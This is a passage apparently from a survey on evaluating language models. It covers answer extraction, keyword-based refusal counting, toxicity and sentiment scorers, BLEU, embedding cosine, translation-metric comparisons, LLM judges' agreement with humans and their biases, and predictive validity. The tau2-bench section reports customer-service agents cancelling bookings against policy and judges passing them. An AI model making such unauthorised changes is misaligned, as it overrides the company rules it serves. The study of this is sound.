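The mistakes also affected some models much more than others. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma-3 4B lost no points, while Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 percentage points and dropped about 18 places in a ranking of the 36 models. Larger models did not reliably lose less, since Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 points.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise correct answers and tried using it only when the program couldn't extract an answer. Agreement on multiple-choice questions rose from 88.8% to only 90.5%, whereas using the classifier for every answer gave 97.7%. (The classifier had some advantage, because it had learned from labels by the same language model.) Most of the errors therefore occurred when the program did extract something, and an evaluator who watches only the rate of failed extractions will miss them.

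Matching is much easier to defend when formal rules define the target. The text format JSON, which programs use to exchange data, requires double quotation marks around names. The output {"refund": 40} is valid, but {'refund': 40} is not, so the shop's payment software would reject it. A program that checks validity applies the rules that define it, so there is almost no gap between proxy and target.

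Pattern matching works best when answers are exact numbers. It agreed with the labels 94.4% of the time on GSM8K, where answers are plain numbers, but only 73.3% on MATH, where an answer can be a formula that people write in several ways. Such checks cover only the formal part of a task, so an output can be valid JSON and still specify a refund of $400 instead of $40.

### Counting refusals by stock phrases

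Researchers often count refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm not able". They want to know whether the model declined to do what the user asked. A *false positive* is a reply that contains one of these phrases but isn't a refusal, and a *false negative* is a refusal that the search misses.

False positives in keyword checks for refusals often come from models that object and then comply. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) describes many such "soft refusals" to yes-or-no questions. The researchers solved this by searching for a yes or a no before searching for refusal phrases.

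Keyword checks miss refusals phrased in unexpected words. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) examined 100 replies that a trained classifier had marked as refusals but a list of phrases had not. People judged 98 of them to be refusals. This is good evidence that the list missed refusals, but it doesn't show how often, because the sample contained only disagreements of this kind.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small models about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions, and collected two sets of 360 replies. In the first set, a search for three phrases, plus a rule that caught very short replies, flagged 67 replies, of which 63 were real refusals. The other 4 were false positives, about 1% of the nearly 300 replies that were not refusals.

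In the second set, the original search found 71 refusals and missed 20 more because the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the search pattern used a straight one. The false-negative rate was at least 22%. All 20 missed refusals were replies to prompts about North Koreans. With the faulty search, Llama 3.1 seemed to refuse those prompts 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, but the corrected figure was 1.76.

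On a more varied test, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies and a trained classifier on 96.3%. Both figures are probably too high, because they exclude replies on which the human annotators disagreed. Phrase matching seems good enough for a rough estimate of one model's refusal rate, if someone has read a sample of its refusals. It is a poor way to compare models that word their refusals differently, or groups of users who receive differently worded refusals.

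### Sentiment and toxicity

The simplest sentiment scorer counts positive words and subtracts negative ones. Take two invented sentences:

- "The immigrant was happy and grateful, as people like him should be."
- "The immigrant fought a terrible disease and mourned every patient she lost."

The first example contains two positive words (happy, grateful) and scores +2, while the second contains five negative ones (fought, terrible, disease, mourned, lost) and scores −5. Yet the first is condescending and the second is admiring. Researchers who study bias call the attitude a text expresses towards a person or group *regard*, to distinguish it from sentiment, the tone of the whole text. A classifier trained to recognise tone doesn't measure regard either.

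Toxicity scores don't measure how a system treats people. In the first set of replies that Kashif and colleagues collected, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Because the refusals were polite, toxic-bert, a widely available toxicity classifier, flagged none of them, so an audit based on it would have missed the difference in refusal rates.

Two word lists did no better. Bias-Lexicon gave refusals low bias scores, so including them made the replies about North Koreans look less biased. HurtLex, a list of hurtful words, picked up the refusals only by accident. Including them raised the score for North Koreans relative to Americans from 0.79 to 1.18, but the researchers traced the whole rise to the entry "can", which matched the first part of "can't". Without that entry, the figure was 0.77.

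A better word list would not solve this problem, because the unequal treatment shows up only across replies and these scorers rate one reply at a time. An evaluator has to count refusals separately for each group. The evidence on refusals comes from one small model and two nationalities, but the scorers' limitation doesn't depend on which model or nationalities were tested.

Mentioning an identity can also raise a toxicity score. Even with "can" excluded, HurtLex flagged 85–90% of the replies that did answer the question, because its entries include words such as "disorder" and "political". A kind reply about someone's disorder could therefore count as hurtful. Trained classifiers can learn the same fault from their examples. Suppose that 10% of the comments in a training set are toxic, but 60% of those containing the word "Muslim" are, because abusive commenters use it so often. A classifier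 that relied only on that word would give "My neighbour is Muslim" a 60% chance of being toxic. Real classifiers also use the rest of the sentence, which reduces the error but may not remove it.

Dialect bias is harder to detect because human raters may share it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, point out that a toxicity classifier might correlate well with human labels because both treat African American English as toxic. A high correlation would then partly reflect shared prejudice. A more useful check is to write the same message in two dialects and see whether the score changes.

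These scorers remain useful when the goal is to measure tone. A company might want to know whether its assistant became curt after an update, or might use toxicity scores to decide which conversations a person should read first. It should use the same version of the classifier throughout, because some online toxicity services have changed their scores over time. Narrow emotions can be fairly easy to detect. Li and colleagues tested eight versions of a gratitude scorer on 2,000 short texts, and the AUC against human labels ranged from 0.94 to 0.97, though the mistakes included an insult that began "Yeah thank you".

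### BLEU, step by step

BLEU compares an output with a reference by counting *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Suppose the reference is "the shop has not sent the refund to your card", and a translation system produces "the shop has sent the refund to your card". BLEU's first ingredient is precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

| Words in a run | Runs in the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
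|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

The four precisions multiply to 0.3125, and the fourth root of that is 0.75. On precision alone, a system could do well by producing a few safe words and stopping. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a *brevity penalty* when the output is shorter than the reference:

penalty = e^(1 − r/c)

Here r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. For a 10-word reference and a 9-word output, the penalty is e^(1 − 10/9), or 0.89. The BLEU score is 0.89 × 0.75 = 0.67, which people usually write as 67.

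The output means the opposite of the reference but still gets two thirds of the maximum score. "Your money is still with us" is a fair paraphrase but scores 0, because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Evaluators normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces the effect of such errors. However, some of BLEU's high correlations with human ratings depended heavily on outliers.

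BLEU can do well where the right answer needs particular words. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compares automatic scores with blind human grades for 45 answers. BLEU correlated with the grades at 0.70, and a similarity score based on sentence embeddings at 0.32. The graders also worked from the reference solution, so some agreement was expected. Still, a legal answer has to name the right rules and tests, so shared wording is probably a better sign of shared content there than in a conversation.

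A correlation of 0.70 may not be the best available, though. In *Beyond String Matching* (2026), which deals with tables that programs extract from PDF files, the best rule-based measure also reached 0.70 against human scores, but every LLM judge did better, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.94.

### Embeddings and the cosine between them

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the program that produces it is an *encoder*. To compare two texts, evaluators usually calculate the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

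cosine = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. The bottom line treats each list as an arrow and multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an encoder turns "the shop has sent the refund" into (4, 8, 1) and "the shop has not sent the refund" into (4, 8, −1). The first two numbers represent the topic, and the third represents whether the shop sent the money. The products add up to 16 + 64 − 1 = 79, and each vector has length √81 = 9, so the cosine is 79/81, or about 0.98. The sentences have opposite third numbers, but the score is still high because the topic numbers are the same and much larger. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and usually no single number represents negation this clearly.

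Researchers have used distances between embeddings to measure social concepts such as novelty, creativity and bias. Li and colleagues criticize this as the "proxy presumption", because the researchers often rename a geometric quantity after a concept without showing that it measures that concept. For example, a new paper may be far from earlier ones because its idea is new or because it uses another field's jargon, and the distance is the same in either case.

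Training an encoder only on texts does not guarantee that any direction in its embedding corresponds to the concept of interest. To prove this, suppose a text depends on the concept and on other factors such as topic and style, all of which follow the same bell-shaped distribution independently. Rotating the factors into new mixtures then leaves the distribution of texts unchanged, so the encoder can't tell the original factors from the mixtures. A particular measure might still work, and comparison with human labels can provide evidence that it does.

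There is little evidence that these measures track the concepts they are meant to measure. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that proposed computational measures of social concepts. Eleven properly tested whether the measure was stable, but only one showed that its measure agreed with an independent measure of the same concept, and none fully ruled out that the score tracked something else, such as topic or style.

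They propose having a language model rewrite each text to remove the concept but keep the topic, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. The idea is sensible, but they don't test it. Their gratitude example also shows how hard it can be to separate a concept from the topic. Topic features accounted for 78% of the variation in the gratitude score, which they count as contamination. But those features came from the words of the texts, so they probably included "thanks", which is itself a sign of gratitude.

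*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows what can go wrong by re-examining an earlier study by Liu. That study used the average cosine between pairs of comments to measure similarity in 6 million comments from two political forums on Reddit. It found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to the earlier trend, while liberals' comments changed much less.

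Conservatives' comments had also shrunk, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. To see whether length affected the cosine, Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. The average cosine was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150 words, a difference eight times as large as the effect in the original study. They then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, no clear difference remained.

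A cosine similarity means little unless you know which encoder produced it. Random pairs of these comments had an average cosine of 0.924 with one encoder, 0.520 with a second and 0.111 with a third. A similarity of 0.9 would therefore be slightly below the random-pair average with the first encoder but far above it with the third.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) responds to a related complaint, that cosines can be arbitrary because they depend on how developers trained the embeddings. The paper argues that the problem disappears if developers scale every embedding to length 1, and one minus the cosine is then exactly half the squared straight-line distance between the two points. Scaling makes the cosine well defined but doesn't settle what it measures. Liu and Shu had scaled their embeddings to length 1 and still found the effect of length.

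Cosine similarity is more reliable for finding texts on the same subject, because topic is then what evaluators want to measure. For finer comparisons, evaluators should at least use the same encoder and compare texts of similar length.

### The 2025 translation comparison

The largest recent comparison of such measures with human ratings is *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 48 automatic scorers. For each pair of languages, the scorers and human raters rated the same translations from about 20 systems.

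The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations. Both figures are versions of pairwise ranking accuracy. One is for pairs of whole systems, and the other is for pairs of translations of the same passage and allows for ties.

| Scorer | How it works | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge without the reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
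| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | The same model without the reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared runs of letters with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Shared runs of words with the reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained scorer that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

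The best LLM judges were better than the older similarity measures at ranking systems, but worse on single passages. Much of the older measures' advantage on single passages may come from having a reference translation, which BLEU had and GPT-4.1 did not. The two versions of TASER are a fairer comparison because both use OpenAI's o3. Adding the reference raised TASER's figure for single passages from 0.499 to 0.549, slightly above BLEU's.

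None of the figures for single passages is impressive. Sentinel-cand, which the organisers included as a warning sign, did slightly better than GPT-4.1, even though it isn't given the original text and so can't measure whether a translation is accurate.

Poor references also make similarity measures less reliable. In three language pairs where human raters had placed the reference well below the best translations, BLEU's figure for whole systems was 0.15 lower than in five pairs with excellent references. GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower. The languages differed too, so poor references may not explain the whole gap.

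BLEU was especially bad at spotting very bad translations. Some systems translated English into Serbian in the wrong alphabet. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, BLEU scored 18% at detecting the worst Serbian translations, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for a second human rater.

These results suggest that BLEU and similar metrics are useful only for comparing whole systems on the same texts when good references exist. Even then, a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one system is better. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a lead of 3 BLEU points gives 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction.

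The older measures also have the advantage that few developers now tune their systems to them. In one evaluation of translation systems, COMET, a scorer trained on human ratings, did worse at ranking the systems than BLEU, an older measure, by 0.709 to 0.770. When the organisers left out systems whose developers had probably tuned them to automatic scores, COMET caught up with BLEU, whose figure hardly changed.

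Overlap measures can also be the best option for languages that trained scorers handle badly. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) used only chrF++, a variant of chrF, for Bhojpuri and Maasai. They acknowledged that chrF++ has often correlated poorly with human judgment, but nobody had shown that the newer scorers worked for these languages at all.

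The organisers did not expect the older measures to do so well on single passages, and they could not fully explain it. The 2025 texts were longer and harder than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied. The 2026 round may not settle the question, because it uses a new method of human annotation, as Garland and Berger (2026) note in *Pterodactyl*, their entry to the competition. If the ranking of scorers changes again, the cause could be the scorers, the texts or the way people rated them.

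## How well do LLM judges track human judgment?

LLM judges depend less on an answer's wording than similarity measures do, but evaluators still need a reason to trust their verdicts, and the usual one is agreement with human verdicts. In some studies, LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, while in others their scores barely correlate with human scores.

### From prompt to verdict

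*TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on inconsistent LLM judges, includes a typical prompt for comparing two chatbots. The judge receives a user's question and two answers, A and B, with instructions to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. Some instructions are meant to prevent known errors, such as "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation". The judge must write a short explanation and end with a letter in square brackets: A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

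A program then extracts the letter. As with benchmark answers, this can fail if the model leaves out the brackets or refuses to choose. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) recorded such cases as "no preference", so a formatting failure looked the same as a tie.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up a judge, including *paired comparison* and *single grading*. In paired comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, and comparing 20 systems takes 190 comparisons per question. In single grading, the judge scores one answer at a time. That takes only 20 gradings per question, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the evaluator switches to another judge.

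In *reference-guided grading*, the judge's prompt also contains a correct solution. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own, but the answers it was grading misled it.

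### The 2023 result

The result that did most to establish LLM judges came from Zheng and colleagues. They compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 expert votes on answers to 80 open-ended questions. They did the same with about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and choose the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

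The models in that study are now long out of date. The figure is also raw agreement, some of which would occur by chance. Suppose two people grade 100 replies, each passes 90 of them, and they agree on 86. If each had passed 90 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example κ is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. If each person had passed 50 replies and they had still agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.72.

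### Fifty-four judges with the right answer in hand

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers from question-answering systems. The judges and three trained annotators compared each answer with the correct one and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0 for a full, partial or failed match. Scores from 36 of the judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score.

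Han and colleagues added kappa because correlation can't detect a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Suppose people give half the answers 0.5 and the other half 1, and a judge scores every answer 0.5 lower. The correlation is 1, yet the judge never gives the same score as the people. Chance would produce agreement on a quarter of the answers, so kappa is (0 − 0.25)/0.75, or about −0.33.

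The annotators' kappa with one another averaged 0.801. To reach the top tier, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 and a kappa no more than one standard deviation below the human level. Of the 54 judges, 27 reached it. Four of these were more than one standard deviation above the human level, although the highest kappa was only 0.813.

In practice, kappa made less difference than the example suggests. All 36 judges that passed the correlation test had a kappa of at least 0.70, so none correlated highly with humans while using the scale very differently. The boundary of the top tier is also rather arbitrary. It includes a judge with a kappa of 0.753 but excludes one with 0.754, because Han and colleagues recalculated the human standard for each judge.

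### Summaries of debates and legal reasoning

LLM judges did much worse in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study of how well AI models summarise public debates. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten social and political questions and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. They also compared it with a second summary.

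The LLM judges received the same questions, opinions and summaries as the human raters. On all four criteria, the correlation between their ratings and the human ratings was 0.4 or lower.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 assess 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then rated how comprehensive each step of its reasoning was, using the court's own reasoning as the standard.

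Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but handles more than two raters and can count near misses as partial agreement. The judges agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.41) than the students did (0.09), but the judges' correlations with the students' average ratings were only 0.16, 0.24 and 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges followed a shared pattern of their own rather than human judgment.

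That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Their alpha was low because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5, so chance alone would have produced most of that agreement. On conciseness, the judges' alpha (0.08) was no higher than the students' (0.11). The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts in the same order.

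Noise in the students' ratings also limits how high the correlations can be. The average of k ratings, each with reliability ρ, has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's ratings, the average of three has a reliability of 0.27/1.18, or 0.23. Even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. The best judge's 0.33 is about 70% of that maximum, which is respectable, but the worst judge's 0.16 is only a third of it.

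### Why the results differ so much

The judges in Han and colleagues' study had the easiest task, because they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched it. The answers they judged ranged from failures to complete successes, because some of the systems had the relevant documents and others didn't. The annotators had relevant expertise and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot phase, and averaging the ratings of three annotators removed some of the remaining noise.

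The law study had reference reasoning too, but every assessment came from one strong model, so a judge had little variation to detect. In the deliberation study, only one person rated each item, and no reference could show whether a summary represented that person's views.

The deliberation researchers trained a small model on 3,600 of the human-rated items. Its ratings of the remaining items had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose judge. The human ratings therefore contained a pattern that the general-purpose judges missed, so noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Some of that pattern may reflect how these particular people used a five-point scale, which matters less than whether a summary represents their views.

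Agreement among LLM judges does not show whether they agree with people. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had four leading models grade answers to Brazilian judicial examinations from 23 models, including their own. The four rankings were almost identical, with a *Kendall's W* of 0.984 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). But the average scores ranged from 1.82 to 6.97 out of 10, and systems that differ so much are easy to rank.

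Pires and colleagues also gave a model the official marking rubric and had it answer the questions. The judges gave these answers an average of 9.96, so they could at least recognise answers that matched the rubric. The researchers acknowledge that the judges could agree and still be wrong, for example if they all reward formal writing or miss the same legal errors. They did not have people grade any of the answers.

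### Position, length and familiar style

Some judging errors come from things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which answers appear. Zheng and colleagues tested for this *position bias* by showing judges two very similar answers and then swapping their order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and an early version of Claude in 24%. That version of Claude preferred whichever answer came first 75% of the time. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, but evaluators who compare good systems often have to choose between similar answers.

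One test for *length bias* added a reworded copy of the list to each of 23 answers that contained lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. More recent judges may still have this bias. Contreras's study of 25 models suggested that LLM judges treated length as verbosity.

Judges may also favour their own style. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude gave its own a 25% higher one, but Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to establish a bias. Pires and colleagues compared the score each judge gave its own answers with the average from the other three judges. Judges scored themselves between 0.29 points below that average and 0.62 points above it, out of 10. The largest difference came from Gemini 3 Pro, which was lenient with almost every model. These results are mildly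 reassuring, but the comparison can't reveal a preference that all four judges share.

A simple remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. Other irrelevant features that sway judges are harder to anticipate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a judge to classify it as harmless.

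### Departing from the rubric

A judge can also give a verdict that has little to do with the criteria in its prompt. Feuer and colleagues investigated this with Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. They had four judges score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also give an overall verdict. They then tried to predict the verdict from the five scores:

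o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, the f terms are the scores on the five criteria, the β terms are weights, and ε is whatever the scores don't explain. They also tried a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. If a judge consistently based its verdicts on the rubric, ε should have been small. But the unexplained share of the variation was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and as much as 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without reasoning first.

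The scores on the separate criteria were also suspiciously similar, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. They may reflect a general impression of each answer rather than a separate assessment of each criterion.

The 90% probably overstates how far the judges departed from the rubric. Their instructions were to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question, so a judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in poetry would have been following them. An equation with fixed weights would leave some of that variation unexplained. This is unlikely to explain the gap between 26% and 90%, though, because all the judges had the same instructions. The four judges were also small or old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current judges.

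The benchmark's final step hides this problem by converting verdicts into Elo-style ratings, a system from chess that gives each player one number based on wins and losses. The five criteria explained more than 99% of the variation in these ratings. This closer fit is partly real, because combining many verdicts cancels out some random error. But a user who sees only the ratings can't tell how loosely the individual verdicts followed the rubric.

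### When the judge answers the wrong question

Even an unbiased judge that follows its instructions gives misleading scores if the instructions ask for the wrong thing. In June 2026, Rodrigues reported that AI agents working as a team spread errors to one another. Three agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent had been given the wrong destination. When every agent received its teammates' messages, the rate of hallucinations (false statements by the models) rose from 0.492 to 0.658, which Rodrigues called contamination.

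Rodrigues later withdrew that claim in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026). The judge may have counted any statement that conflicted with the facts as a hallucination. If a planner wrote that the booking agent had said Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, such a judge would record a hallucination, even though the planner had caught the error. Agents that see more of one another's messages have more errors to report, so their hallucination score would rise even if none of them adopted those errors.

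The outputs from the June study no longer existed, so Rodrigues re-scored those from a later version, in which the original judge had found a similar rise of 0.265. Three new judges from different companies labelled 1,832 outputs, recording for each fact whether the agent asserted a wrong value itself or attributed it to someone else. The rise was 0.20 when Rodrigues counted both kinds of statement, but it disappeared when only assertions counted (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.004). The other two agents produced 50 outputs while they could see their teammates' messages. They never asserted the wrong destination in these outputs, and in 49 they attributed it to another agent or source.

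A more accurate judge would not have solved this problem, because accurate answers to the original question still produced most of the false effect. The corrected result is less certain than the finding that the original was wrong, because it depends on only ten trials with shared messages, people have not yet checked the labels, and later trials with other judges gave mixed results.

A single verdict on a customer-service agent may also have to cover several questions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 conversations on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. An LLM judge read each conversation and a log of the agent's actions, then passed or failed the conversation. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations separately on three questions: whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed company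 policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone.

Im compared the judge with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final database against the correct one, and with a simple rule that checks only whether a change was due and whether one occurred. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations:

| Method | Task | Policy | Database change |
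|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Simple rule | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| LLM judge | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| LLM judge with the policy document | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Pass every conversation | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The judge did little better than a baseline that passed everything, and no method beat that baseline on policy. Yet when the judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. The judge passed all 11 of the labelled conversations in which the agent had made a change it shouldn't have, such as cancelling a booking when the policy didn't allow it.

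The judge still passed all 11 when it had the policy document, so the question was not the only problem. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them without the document and none with it. But with the document, it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The simple rule failed all 11 but only 2 of the 55. The rule had an advantage, because the benchmark indicated whether each task called for a change. A company could define this in advance for each type of request, which would be much easier than specifying the correct final database.

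### Can human ratings validate a judge?

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before properly testing their validity. They question whether judges can stand in for people, whether they evaluate competently, and whether they are as scalable and cheap as users assume. Their most important objection is that a correlation with human ratings can validate a judge only if the ratings measure the right thing, and researchers have often collected those ratings with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.

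SummEval is a collection of human-rated summaries that researchers often use to test LLM judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. When researchers later tested LLM judges on these summaries, one group used a scale from 1 to 3, another used one from 1 to 100, and a third gave no definition of fluency. A low correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' scores could therefore result from differences in their instructions.

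Chehbouni and colleagues also warn against treating a judge's explanation as evidence for its verdict. An explanation can be convincing even if it has nothing to do with how the judge reached that verdict.

People also disagree with each other, so a judge can't reasonably be expected to match any one person perfectly. Im's two annotators had a kappa of 0.69 on whether the agent handled the task correctly but only 0.31 on whether it followed policy, even after they had met to agree on the criteria. But the level of agreement between people isn't a complete standard, because a judge can exceed it by ignoring a minority. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% don't. Two random people agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), while a judge that always answers "offensive" agrees with a random person 60% of the time. Han and colleagues accept that their four most consistent judges might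 be unusually accurate or might be oversimplifying, and their data can't show which.

It also matters who did the rating. Disagreement with hurried or untrained crowdworkers may even count in a judge's favour. Chehbouni and colleagues quote an early study suggesting that ChatGPT might already label text better than crowdworkers, and cite evidence that the quality of work on Amazon's crowdwork platform has declined. But more expertise isn't always better. A lawyer can assess an argument about freedom of expression better than most people, but the person who wrote an opinion is usually the best judge of whether a summary represents it.

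### When the judge shapes what it checks

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) worry about *circularity*, which arises when the same judge influences both a system and its evaluation. They demonstrated it with 60 systems from a 2024 search competition. An LLM judge called Umbrela ordered 8% of the pairs of systems differently from human assessors. After the researchers used Umbrela to re-rank each system's search results, as a developer might, that share rose to 18%. Twelve of the re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human assessors.

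Some of this rise may have a less worrying cause. Re-ranking made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank. People also judged the re-ranked results to be better, so developers have good reason to re-rank with an LLM judge. The danger is in also using that judge, or a closely related one, for the final evaluation.

Human ratings can become circular as well. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before giving their own tended to go along with it, even when it was wrong. If annotators only approve or correct a judge's labels, they agree with the judge partly because they saw its labels first. Dietz and colleagues recommend planting errors among the labels to see whether annotators notice them. A safer approach is to have at least some people rate the outputs before they see any verdict.

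### Are human ratings the target?

Whether human ratings are the target depends on what the evaluator wants to know. One test is whether the target would change if the raters changed their minds. If everyone who contributed to a debate thinks a summary misrepresents them, that is very strong evidence that it does, and an LLM judge that disagrees is almost certainly wrong. Ratings are similarly strong evidence of whether people find a reply polite or prefer one poem to another. In these cases the ratings are close to the target, although a single rating may be careless and an average may hide real disagreement.

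Human ratings are only a proxy for facts such as whether a support assistant refunded a customer $40. Everyone who reads the assistant's reply may believe that it did when it didn't. A payment record is better evidence than any number of raters. The same applies to whether a proof is valid or a program works. An LLM judge that agrees perfectly with people in such cases also copies their mistakes, so evaluators should check it against the facts wherever they can.

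Many targets, such as legal reasoning, are partly a matter of opinion and partly a matter of fact, so an evaluator may need to separate the two. In Raina and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 also predicted how the court would rule. The students rated its reasoning almost equally comprehensive when the prediction was right (4.27 out of 5) and when it was wrong (4.20). Their ratings may measure thoroughness well, but an LLM judge that reproduced them exactly would be almost useless for identifying correct predictions.

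## Do good scores predict good results in use?

People who deploy an AI system want to know how well it will work for them, and agreement with human raters is only indirect evidence of that. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which test scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as how well trainee pilots later fly. Researchers check it by scoring systems on a proxy and then observing the same systems in conditions closer to real use.

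People may expect a model that scores 80% on a benchmark to succeed about 80% of the time at work, or only to do better than a model that scores 60%. These expectations need separate checks, because a benchmark can overstate how well every model works and still rank the models correctly.

### Medical exams, records and patients

MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, compared it with patient records from a large academic medical centre. They matched each question with ten patients whose doctors had written the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in their assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on the questions and on the patient cases:

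| Model | Exam questions | All patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the patient cases than on the exam. The exam offers a choice of answers, which a real case doesn't, and its descriptions leave out most of the irrelevant detail in real records. The ranking also changed, with Llama 3 doing best on the patient cases despite having the second-lowest exam score.

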